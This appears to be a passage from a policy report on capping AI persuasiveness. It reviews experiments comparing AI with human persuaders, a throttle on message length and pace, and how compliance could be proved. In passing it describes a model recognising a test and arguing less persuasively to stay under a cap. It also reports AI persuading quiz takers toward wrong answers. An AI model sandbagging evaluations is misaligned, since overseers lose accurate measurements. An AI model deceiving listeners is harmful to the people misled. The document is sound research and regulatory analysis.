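Judged quality and attitude change are related, however. Belluzzo and colleagues asked raters for their position before and after each debate. Positions tended to move towards the side the rater chose as the winner, whether human or AI. It isn't clear whether good arguments changed the raters' minds or raters gave the win to the side they had come to agree with.

Llama 3.1 would have passed under a cap based on judges' scores with almost any margin. Passing would show that it debates about as well as experienced humans, but not how far it shifts opinion when no one argues against it.

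### Language models as listeners

The cheapest way to test how persuasive a model is is to replace the human listener with another model. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model plays a con artist and tries to persuade GPT-4o, playing someone who has just received $100, to make a payment. OpenAI found that o1 got a payment in 27% of 1,000 conversations. It later reported a rate of 79% for o3-mini without safeguards, although o3-mini obtained only 9% of the available money.

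Human raters did not find a similar gap. On ChangeMyView, o1 and o3-mini scored in the same range. In the political message comparison, o1 did slightly better than GPT-4o and o3-mini did worse. Both results could be right, because running a con and writing a good argument are different skills. But tactics that don't work on people may also work on GPT-4o.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested directly whether models react to arguments as people do. They used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, in which one reply had earned a delta, the original poster's mark of a changed view, and the other had not. Eight models played the original poster and decided whether each reply had changed their view. They were right between 54% and 59% of the time, against 50% for chance, and GPT-5.5 did best.

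Some disagreement is inevitable because different arguments persuade different people, but the errors followed a pattern. The models' judgments matched one another much more closely than they matched the humans'. Replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade people, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. Training or selecting an AI to persuade models would therefore favor replies that are less likely to persuade people. The models also erred in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted many arguments that had failed to persuade the real poster, and GLM-4.7 rejected many that had succeeded. Changing the simulated listener could therefore change an AI's measured strength even if its arguments stayed the same.

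Moore and colleagues found something similar in conversations, where the choice of simulated listener affected which persuaders ranked highest. They built a more realistic listener, which keeps track of several linked beliefs and updates them after each message. A language model judge scored its resemblance to a human at 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for ordinary models told to play a listener. This is promising, though it relies on a language model to recognise human behaviour. For now, simulated listeners can help a developer choose which prompts to test on people, but they cannot provide a value for either effect in the inequality.

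### Problems with the human tests

Experiments with real people also have weaknesses, some of which affect a relative cap less than an absolute one. Participants are paid, typically about £12 an hour, to read the messages, whereas people outside an experiment can simply stop reading. Hackenburg and his co-authors warn in both sets of experiments that this kind of attention may be hard to get elsewhere. If paid attention inflates the human and AI effects equally, it cancels out of the difference between them. But it may inflate the AI effect more, because the AI messages were far longer than the human ones and so depended more on people being paid to read them.

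Participants may also report a change of mind because they think the researchers want one. A neutral control conversation doesn't remove this bias, because nobody in that group has been pushed towards a particular answer. The bias cancels out of a comparison between human and AI persuaders only if it is equally strong for both. Signing a real petition with one's name is better evidence of persuasion than moving a slider on a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that some of AI's effect on attitudes was still detectable months later, which would be surprising if participants had only been trying to please the researchers.

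Strong persuaders look more alike when listeners start near the top of the scale. A listener who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise only 5 points, however good the arguments are. In the same experiments, AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among listeners who started at the 25th percentile of agreement, but 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues say limited room for change may be part of the reason. A developer could exploit this by testing its AI on people who mostly agree already, to bring its measured lead within the margin. Moore and colleagues avoided the problem by having the AI argue against whichever side each listener started on.

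A weak human comparison group makes a merely competent AI look superhuman. Belluzzo and colleagues ran their debates partly because many earlier studies had compared AI with weak human baselines. Ordinary survey workers are much less persuasive than elite debaters, so a test report is hard to interpret unless it fully describes the people the AI was compared with.

### Standards for human baselines

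*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, but most of what it asks about human baselines applies equally well to persuasion. Developers should state:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them;
- how well they did, and any differences between their test and the AI's;
- the conditions they worked under, including what resources they could use.

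A developer with no human baseline should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible, and give some other reference point.

OpenAI's account of the ChangeMyView test falls short of this. OpenAI reports the number of ratings but not the number of human writers, and describes the writers only as Reddit users whose replies had been persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues come much closer. They report the size, pay, preparation and practice of each human group. They also disclose that human persuaders could not paste in text or start typing while they waited for a reply, which may have held them back. The ban on pasting kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a real campaigner could have prepared answers ready, so the measured baseline may be somewhat low.

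Developers do not yet meet the STREAM standard consistently, even in the field it was written for. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' spring 2025 reports with the standard and found that they included many of the details inconsistently and that a few were missing from all three.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more general checklist, recommends trying out a test and calibrating its baselines before relying on it. For a cap, that would mean checking that the human experts outperform ordinary people on the chosen task, since debating titles or years of canvassing do not guarantee that they will.

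The checklist also covers contamination, where a model has seen the test material in training, and evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. ChangeMyView is vulnerable to contamination because the posts and the winning replies are public. Live conversations with new listeners largely avoid contamination, but a model could still recognise the test and argue less persuasively than usual, staying under a cap that it would exceed in ordinary use.

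## Experiments that set AI against human persuaders

For years the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (2023), combined 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found no overall difference. The AI in those experiments played roles such as virtual assistant, robot journalist and doctor. The paper came out too early to include much work on large language models. AI did worse against skilled opponents. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues mention a 2021 autonomous debating system that could not match professional debaters.

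*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven papers published or posted by May 2025, with 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. But the results varied far more than chance would explain, so AI may have been more persuasive than humans in some settings and less in others. The average is also a poor guide to an agent like the café owner's, because seven of the 12 comparisons tested single written messages rather than conversations, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

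Predictions about AI's persuasive power varied widely. In a 2023 post cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it had superhuman general intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on what they saw as the median outcome for AI, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest" (as quoted by a reader on the pair's newsletter, AI Snake Oil). This prediction does not rule out AI outperforming experts at other kinds of persuasion.

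### Debates with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and humans in live conversation. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers recruited 900 people in the US and staged 600 short debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to use these facts to argue more persuasively. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

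The best-known result, that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time, is converted from a difference in odds. When GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in an ordinary debate between two humans (95% interval 26% to 161%). That is an odds ratio of 1.812, which corresponds to 1.812 / (1 + 1.812), or 64.4%. So if one participant debated GPT-4 and another debated a human, and one opponent was more persuasive than the other, the more persuasive one would be GPT-4 about 64 times in 100.

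The 64% figure is not the share of participants whose minds GPT-4 changed, and it doesn't measure the size of the change. A simpler analysis put the change at 0.36 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The 64% figure also applies only to GPT-4 with personal facts. Without them, the odds were 21.9% higher than for humans, or about 55% by the same formula, but the interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher, so the result is compatible with GPT-4 and humans being equally persuasive.

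GPT-4 clearly beat humans only when it had the personal facts, but the versions with and without the facts may have been equally persuasive. The original paper concluded that the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive, based on a direct comparison of the two versions with a p-value of 0.04. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) acknowledged a calculation error in September 2026 and raised the p-value to 0.07, so the difference was no longer statistically significant.

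The human baseline in this experiment was also low. The human opponents were online survey workers paid a flat €2.50, arguing for sides they had not chosen, with three or four minutes for each stage of the debate. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal facts, participants tended to move towards the side they had been arguing for. The café owner's neighbour, who only has to listen and reply, might be easier to persuade than someone whose task is to argue back. Still, the amount of text cannot explain GPT-4's lead, because its prompt limited it to one or two sentences per stage and it wrote less than the humans did.

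### Persuaders with money at stake

An obvious objection to such comparisons is that the humans had little reason to try hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a quiz that offered money to quiz takers for correct answers and to human persuaders for getting them to choose a given answer, which was sometimes wrong. The experiment had 354 quiz takers with a human persuader, 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 180 with no persuader. Each answered ten questions with two possible answers, and knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

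Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuader's answer 59.9% of the time. The 7.6-point difference has an interval of 4.7 to 10.6. These rates overstate how much persuasion took place, because many quiz takers would have chosen the correct answer anyway. Comparing accuracy with that of people who took the quiz alone gives a persuasive effect in the sense that a cap requires:

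| Persuader | Accuracy when the persuader pushed the right answer | Effect | Accuracy when the persuader pushed the wrong answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | | 70.2% | |
| Humans | 78.0% | 7.8 pp | 62.4% | 7.8 pp |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 12.2 pp | 55.1% | 15.1 pp |

Claude's lead was 4.4 points when it told the truth and 7.3 points when it lied, so it would have exceeded a cap with a 5-point margin only when it lied. The difference may partly reflect the difficulty of the quiz, since accuracy that starts at 70% has much more room to fall than to rise.

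The lead also depended on the model. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, quiz takers followed the AI 62.6% of the time and human persuaders 59.3% of the time on the same types of question, a difference that was not statistically significant. DeepSeek did beat humans when it argued for wrong answers. The follow-up's comparison with humans is weaker, though, because it reused the results of the human persuaders in the first experiment.

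Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point per question, to about 4 by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude was lying, and quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers followed it less often afterwards. A test that covers only a person's first exchange with an AI may therefore overstate how persuasive the AI will be to someone who has noticed it giving a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, so the result needs confirming.

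Paying the humans did not make them good persuaders. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, against 70 for Claude. One of them, trying to convince a quiz taker that the country southeast of Australia is New Zealand, argued only that it "sounds better". Claude's confident tone may also have helped, since its use of words such as "definitely" and "completely" was associated with greater success. Hölbling and colleagues included both this experiment and the GPT-4 debates in their average, which still showed parity between humans and AI.

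### Recruiting stronger humans

Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against people who are good at persuasion, which neither of the experiments above did. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 listeners, 295 human persuaders and 18,978 conversations.

The researchers began with ordinary survey workers, called "random laypeople." To find better persuaders in the same population, they held a four-round elimination tournament in which 1,154 workers competed over three weeks and 9,475 conversations. Roughly the top tenth, called "selected laypeople," went on to the main experiment.

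The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international debating competition. They had nearly nine years of competitive experience on average and included four world champions and 11 continental champions. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, and half of them had held roughly 10,000 or more conversations in their careers.

| Group | Number | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Preparation |
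|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | £10 for the top 10% | None |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | About £8 per conversation; prizes for the top four | 4 days' notice; about 13 tournament conversations |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Prizes for the top four | 7 days' notice |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | About £8.50 per conversation; prizes for the top four | 21 days' notice; about 8 hours of paid research; about 5 practice conversations |
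| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the 56 | £30 | About £10 per conversation; prizes for the top four | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool |

The prizes ranged from £250 to £1,000. The bonus for each conversation was £15 multiplied by the persuader's effectiveness relative to AI, so a debater who matched the AI would have earned £15. The debaters also voted on which ten policies everyone would argue about, choosing those on which they expected to be most persuasive. Their choices included keeping the monarchy, banning social media for under-16s and returning historic objects such as the Parthenon Marbles.

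Software randomly assigned each listener on arrival, and humans and AI models were online during the same four-hour windows each day. Conversations lasted a median of six turns and at most ten, and listeners could leave after their second turn. Listeners assigned to a human were less likely to get a conversation, because a human had to be free, but the researchers found that this did not affect the AI's lead. In the first two experiments, listeners were also more likely to drop out of conversations with humans, but AI remained ahead in a worst-case calculation.

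The AI persuaders across the experiments were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the policy conversations, all the models were instructed to rely on information, the approach that had changed attitudes most in earlier research.

### How far AI was ahead

AI moved listeners by about 12.9 points compared with the control conversation, and no human group came close.

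| Human group | Effect (95% interval) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 pp (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 pp (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached elite debaters | 9.7 pp (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 pp (2.5 to 5.7) |

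The canvassers had far more experience than the selected laypeople but did no better. They usually work face to face and, unlike the laypeople, had no practice on the chat platform. A regulator who chose professionals, assuming they would set a high baseline, could end up with a lower one than a tournament among survey workers would produce.

AI's lead over the elite debaters is 4.6 points when its results are pooled across all three experiments on attitudes. The lead is 6.0 points (4.6 to 7.4) when the debaters are compared only with the AI in their own experiment, which moved listeners by about 14 points. The table's figure for AI's lead over the coached debaters also comes from a single experiment, so adding it to their effect gives 13.8 points rather than 12.9.

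For a cap, 6.0 is the better figure because it compares listeners whom the software randomly assigned to an AI or a human persuader during the same weeks, and the pooled figure of 4.6 is no more precise. If a cap allowed a lead of 4.5 points and a regulator had to prove a breach, the 6.0 figure would be sufficient because its whole interval is above 4.5, but the 4.6 figure would not. A rule would therefore have to specify in advance which AI conversations count.

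### What coaching changed

Board game players have improved by studying AI that beats them, so human persuaders might catch up the same way. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the elite debaters back and gave them a coaching tool built around the AI they had lost to. The debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions, and review their own transcripts. They could also see how much each conversation had changed the listener's view and what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions with the tool, they argued about the same policies again.

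The human persuaders did become more like the AI, writing messages that were 19% longer and making about 50% more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the improvement could be due to chance. The gap between them and the AI in the same experiment narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1.

The experiment suggests that a human-expert baseline won't rise quickly just because humans can study AI. But these debaters trained for only eight hours and had never before received feedback on how persuasive they were, so months of practice might help more.

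### The best individuals

A group average could hide a few people who are as persuasive as AI. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 humans in the first two experiments, with two estimates for each debater who returned. All 318 estimates fell below AI's effect of 13.9 points in those experiments, and the highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

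Elite debaters held only about 18 conversations each, so a run of open-minded listeners could make an average debater look exceptional. To guard against this, the researchers used a method that pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, and does so more strongly when there is less data. This also makes truly exceptional people harder to detect, so the researchers repeated the analysis without it. Three of the 318 estimates were then higher than AI's by a statistically significant margin, but about 16 would be expected to be by chance even if all of these people were only as persuasive as AI.

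The researchers also estimated how much people within each group really differ in persuasiveness. The estimated standard deviation was zero for the elite debaters and 0.7 points across all the groups. If the latter is right, someone better than about 98% of their group would be only 1.4 points above its average. The researchers estimated that a new member of any of these groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating AI. On this task, AI appears to have passed the 99% mark that worried Burtell and Woodside.

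This simplifies the design of a cap, because whether the baseline is a group's average or its best member seems to matter less than which group it is and how testers prepare its members. The selected laypeople beat the random ones by 2.5 points. If ordinary people differ by only 0.7 points, even a tournament that perfectly identified the top tenth would raise the average by only about 1.2 points. Practice and higher pay probably account for much of the rest of the gap, so a tester could raise or lower the baseline by changing either.

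### Real donations

The fourth experiment measured donations rather than opinions. After a conversation (median length ten minutes), listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to use concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

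Compared with the control conversation, AI raised donations by 21.3 points, or about 21p per listener, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 points. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported effects of 17.2 and 6.4 points. In that version, AI outperformed the canvassers both because the share of listeners who gave anything was 6.0 points higher and because those who gave donated 12.9p more on average.

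Listeners rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, although its instructions covered only one. The differences were largest for helping people plan how to give and for leading them from small commitments to larger ones. Listeners also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. They gave these ratings after the conversation, so those who had just decided to give generously may have remembered their partner more fondly.

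The human baseline in this comparison is unreliable. In the June version, the interval around the canvassers' effect ran from 0 to 12.8 points, so the true effect could have been twice the estimate or almost nothing. Any ratio based on that estimate is therefore very uncertain. The task was also far from the canvassers' usual work. Their past donors had given an average of about £36 each, but in this experiment the canvassers typed messages to strangers about how to divide a pound.

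### How much weight the results can bear

The finding that AI beats experts rests largely on one group's work. Hackenburg and colleagues released their paper as a preprint, before peer review. They registered their main analyses in advance and published their data and code, so other researchers can check the statistics. But they have shared only 24 transcripts, because the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, doesn't allow the rest to go to third parties. One of its reasons is that transcripts labelled with their results could help someone train a persuasive model. Outsiders therefore can't read most of the conversations to judge whether the humans argued well.

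The earlier experiments give some support, but they are not fully independent. Salvi helped lead both the GPT-4 debates and the quiz experiment, and Luke Hewitt and Ben Tappin worked on both the quiz experiment and the tests against experts. Peer review doesn't guarantee correct results either. The GPT-4 debates appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, and the calculation error went uncorrected for almost 16 months.

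All of these experiments used typed conversations between strangers, with little at stake for the listener. Typing removes the canvasser's voice and face, which may be a large part of their skill. Hackenburg and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this explains AI's lead. Political messages are only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and a recent experiment found that adding attentive, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. But neither result comes from an in-person contest between a human and an AI. The human groups also contained no salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who often have to persuade people when a lot of money or power is involved.

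For the same reason, the experiments don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. AI has out-persuaded trained humans on policy questions, where listeners lose nothing by changing their minds. Giving away part of a £1 bonus goes only trivially against the listener's financial interest, and many people are glad to give to children in need. Claude persuaded quiz takers to choose wrong answers and lose money, but the human persuaders it beat were untrained. A direct test would need skilled human persuaders, and listeners with something serious to lose, and would be hard to run ethically.

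### How the baseline changes the cap

The table gives the reduction in persuasive effect that a cap would require of an AI as persuasive as the systems in these experiments. With coached debaters as the baseline, the reduction is 1 − 9.7/12.9, or 25%, if the cap allows no margin above the baseline, and 1 − 12.7/12.9, or 2%, if it allows a margin of 3 points.

| Human baseline | AI's effect relative to the humans' | Reduction with no margin | Reduction with a 3-point margin |
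|---|---|---|---|
| Coached elite debaters | 1.3 times | 25% | 2% |
| Elite debaters | 1.6 times | 36% | 12% |
| Selected laypeople | 1.8 times | 44% | 21% |
| Professional canvassers | 1.9 times | 47% | 23% |
| Random laypeople | 2.7 times | 64% | 40% |
| Professional canvassers, donations | 3.2 times | 69% | 55% |

A cap at "human level" could therefore remove a quarter of AI's effect on attitudes or nearly two thirds of it. With a 3-point margin and coached debaters as the baseline, the cap would require almost no reduction. Matching the canvassers on donations would remove more than two thirds of AI's effect on donations. Someone who wants AI to be no more persuasive than the people who usually knock on doors would choose the canvassers as the baseline, which would cut AI's effect on attitudes by almost twice as much as using the coached debaters.

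The percentages are imprecise. The coached debaters' true effect could plausibly be from 7.7 to 11.8 points, which alone widens the 25% reduction to a range of about 9% to 40%. The reduction would be 30% if it were calculated from the AI in the debaters' own experiment, which had an effect of 13.8 points. A regulator could narrow the range by testing more people, but would still have to choose which group to use as the baseline.

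A reduction of this size is possible, at least in a laboratory. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to the length and pace of human messages, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

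## Holding an AI to human level and proving it

Hackenburg and colleagues in effect imposed a cap when they slowed the AI down, though their aim was to explain its lead, not to try out a regulation. In their first experiment, elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply averaging 54 words, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers suspected that AI's lead came from this gap in throughput, the amount of text a persuader delivers in a given time, so in their second experiment they held some of the AI persuaders to a debater's length and pace.

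### Slowing the AI down

The delay was easy to impose. Software held back each message for a random time that averaged about 92 seconds. Length was harder, because models often overshot or undershot a target of 51 words. The researchers let individual messages vary and corrected the average instead, by giving each model a new target every day:

l = (E − p·M) / (1 − p)

E is the average length they wanted by the end, p is the share of the planned sample they had already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. The result, l, is the length they asked for next. Suppose E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the sample. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. If it averages 45 words over the remaining 60%, its final average is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51.

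The correction has to come early, because if the average were still 60 words with 90% of the sample collected, the formula would give a message length of −30 words. In practice, the slowed AI averaged 55 words, slightly over the target but slightly under the coached debaters' 59.

The slowed AI held 1,396 conversations and the coached debaters 1,081. AI's lead fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The slowed AI scored 4.2 points lower than unrestricted AI in the same experiment (2.8 to 5.5).

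The AI's messages were matched to the debaters' in length, but its conversations lasted longer, at 6.4 turns against 4.7. Multiplying turns by message length gives roughly 350 words per conversation for the AI and 280 for the debaters. The AI therefore used about a quarter more text to be as persuasive as the debaters, and might have been less persuasive than them under a limit on total words.

### Why less text might persuade less

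Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains the result. Slowing the AI cut the number of fact-checkable claims it made in a conversation (its claim density) from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density predicted persuasive effect with an R² of 0.89, where 1 is perfect prediction. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, with an R² of 0.75.

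Listeners' ratings are consistent with this. On 100-point scales, they rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for argument strength and for how much they felt they had learned. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and listeners found it more human.

More claims could make a case more persuasive because each adds a little, or because a long list makes the case look strong. A longer list is also more likely to include the one fact that matters to a particular listener. The café owner's neighbour may be unmoved by 29 statistics about traffic but change his mind at the thirtieth, which is about the road outside his daughter's school.

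All of this evidence about claims is correlational, because the researchers randomly assigned listeners to persuaders but did not randomly assign the number of claims. Slowing the AI changed its message length, the waiting time and the number of claims together, and any of these could have reduced its effect. Someone who waits a minute and a half for a reply has time to think of objections, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI's long, rapid messages may leave listeners less chance to do so. A cleaner experiment would hold length and pace fixed and vary only the number of claims.

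The debaters' figures also complicate the explanation. Coaching increased their claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made about 4.6 after coaching. The slowed AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. Either the debaters chose their claims better, or each additional claim adds less after the first few. The number of claims is therefore a rough guide to persuasive effect, and a regulator who set the same claim limit for everyone would be assuming that all claims are equally persuasive.

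### Other ways to make an AI more persuasive

A regulator would also want to know what else raises an AI's persuasive effect, and whether a rule could cover it. The best evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Its three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers randomly varied the model, its instructions, any special training and whether it had information about the listener. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from about 91,000 conversations, and a version with web search to rate the claims' accuracy. On a sample of messages, these counts and ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

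| What changed | Gain in persuasive effect | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a single 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 pp | 6.1 to 6.9 pp |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size | 3.5 pp | 8.6 pp |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 pp | 7.3 pp |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 pp | 9.8 pp |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 pp | 8.3 pp |
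| Ten times the computing power in training (predicted) | 1.6 pp | 10.6 pp |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 pp | 8.5 pp |

Personalization and model size would be the easiest to limit, but limiting them would reduce persuasive power the least. Data protection law can restrict the information an agent has about the neighbour, but this would lower its persuasive effect by less than half a point. Regulators can find the data centres needed for very large training runs, but the experiments showed no reliable link between size and persuasive effect among commercial models.

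Post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, matters more. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift it most, much as Burtell and Woodside had feared in 2023. According to a preprint of the same paper, this raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model. Anyone can download the Llama model, so a rule that binds only the big AI companies would not cover everyone who uses it.

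A regulator could still make the method harder to copy. Training a reward model requires thousands of conversations labelled with how much each one changed the listener's mind, and the UK AI Security Institute already withholds such data. The researchers trained their reward model through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, so companies that offer such services could refuse customers who want to train one.

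But a ban on training for persuasion would not necessarily have prevented the 3.5-point increase in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart. The experiments don't show that OpenAI was trying to make the newer version more persuasive. Training that makes an assistant more informative or fluent may also make it more persuasive.

Instructions are harder still to control. "Use facts and evidence" is something anyone can type, and few people would want to forbid it.

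Conversation is easy to observe, and a rule could limit agents to one message. In a 2025 *PNAS* experiment described by Bocconi University, Röttger, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models each write persuasive messages of about 200 words. These messages moved readers about as much as human-written ones did. That fits the idea that AI's lead shrinks when humans and AI write the same amount, though the models were older ones such as GPT-4. But a one-message rule would also stop the neighbour from asking the agent a question.

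### Persuasion and accuracy

The changes that made AI more persuasive in the 2025 experiments tended to make it less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing the most persuasive replies reduced the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination, but 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

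False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. That test was weak, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But the 2026 experiments support the same conclusion, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive effect.

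A rule requiring accuracy would be worthwhile for its own sake but a poor way to enforce a cap, because an agent that replaced each false claim with a true one would probably be about as persuasive as before. Listeners can't be relied on to enforce accuracy either. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied.

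### When facts don't help

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the persuasive value of facts depends on the model. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered the US minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Some of the AI persuaders were told to use facts, in instructions copied word for word from the 2025 experiments, and the others got no advice on how to persuade.

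Overall, the instructions made no difference. They helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, which increased agreement with its side by 20.3 percentage points with them and 17.4 without. But GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, had also done worse with the instructions in the first experiment, so the drop is unlikely to be a fluke. (These figures count people who crossed over to agreement, so they are not comparable with shifts on a 100-point scale.)

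They also had a language model rate how prominently each conversation featured sources, evidence and numbers, and found no association with attitude change. Calls to action, such as urging the listener to phone a representative, had the strongest association. This doesn't directly contradict the findings on claim density, because the model rated prominence rather than counting claims, and a conversation can contain many claims without citing a source. It is still a reason not to regulate claims alone. GPT-5 was most persuasive with the instructions that made it rely less on evidence.

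### The limits of a speed limit

A limit on conduct needs a proxy that inspectors can observe. A throttle, which limits the length and pace of messages, would provide one, because anyone with the chat log can count the words and check the times. The throttle would have to apply to the persuasive agent rather than the underlying model, because the same model also writes code and summarises contracts, and 51-word answers would make it useless for either. Someone would then have to decide which agents are persuading people. A campaign that runs a downloaded model on its own computers could also remove the throttle.

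The bigger problem is that developers would adapt. The slowed AI in the experiment used instructions that researchers had found to work best without a length limit, and nobody had trained it to be as persuasive as possible in 51 words. In the 2025 experiments, a reward model made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive while adding only 1.15 claims per conversation. The researchers estimated that each claim adds 0.3 points, so the extra claims account for about 0.35 points, and most of the gain probably came from something other than the number of claims. A developer could apply the same method to short messages and recover part of the persuasiveness lost to the throttle.

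Developers could also exploit gaps in a limit on message length. The experiment made people and machines take turns, but an ordinary messaging app would let an agent send six short messages in a row, or attach a chart or a link to a long article. A rule on average length, like the one in the experiment, would let a company send long messages to undecided voters and offset them with short ones to people who had already decided. A workable throttle would have to limit the total text each listener receives, including attachments.

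Shorter messages also have a drawback for listeners, who felt they had learned much less from the slowed AI. Suppose the neighbour asks how the closure would affect ambulances, deliveries and parking. A good answer might take 200 words, and he would get it in pieces over several minutes. An exception for answers to direct questions would help him, but agents would learn to invite questions.

The same throttle also wouldn't bring AI down to every human baseline. The slowed AI had an effect of about 9.7 points, which matched the coached debaters but was still nearly 3 points above the professional canvassers and twice the effect of ordinary survey workers. These comparisons are approximate because they are made across experiments, but the gaps are large. A regulator who chose canvassers as the baseline would need a stricter limit, but no experiment shows how strict it would have to be.

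The throttle may also have less effect where persuasion depends less on information. Hackenburg and colleagues tested it on opinions about policy, not on donations or signatures, and an agent needs very few words to ask for a signature. No one has tested it on speech either. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, including thinking time, and people talk several times faster. A spoken conversation would therefore remove much of AI's throughput advantage without any rule, and if AI were still more persuasive, slowing it to a human pace would not help.

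### What counts as proof

Someone still has to test whether the throttled AI is within the cap. The natural method is a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. For a cap, the direction is reversed, and the developer has to show that its AI is not more persuasive than the humans by more than m.

The test assumes the AI is over the limit unless the developer shows that the top of the 95% interval is below the margin, m. The slowed AI, whose interval ended at 1.6, would pass with a margin of 2 points and fail with a margin of 1.5.

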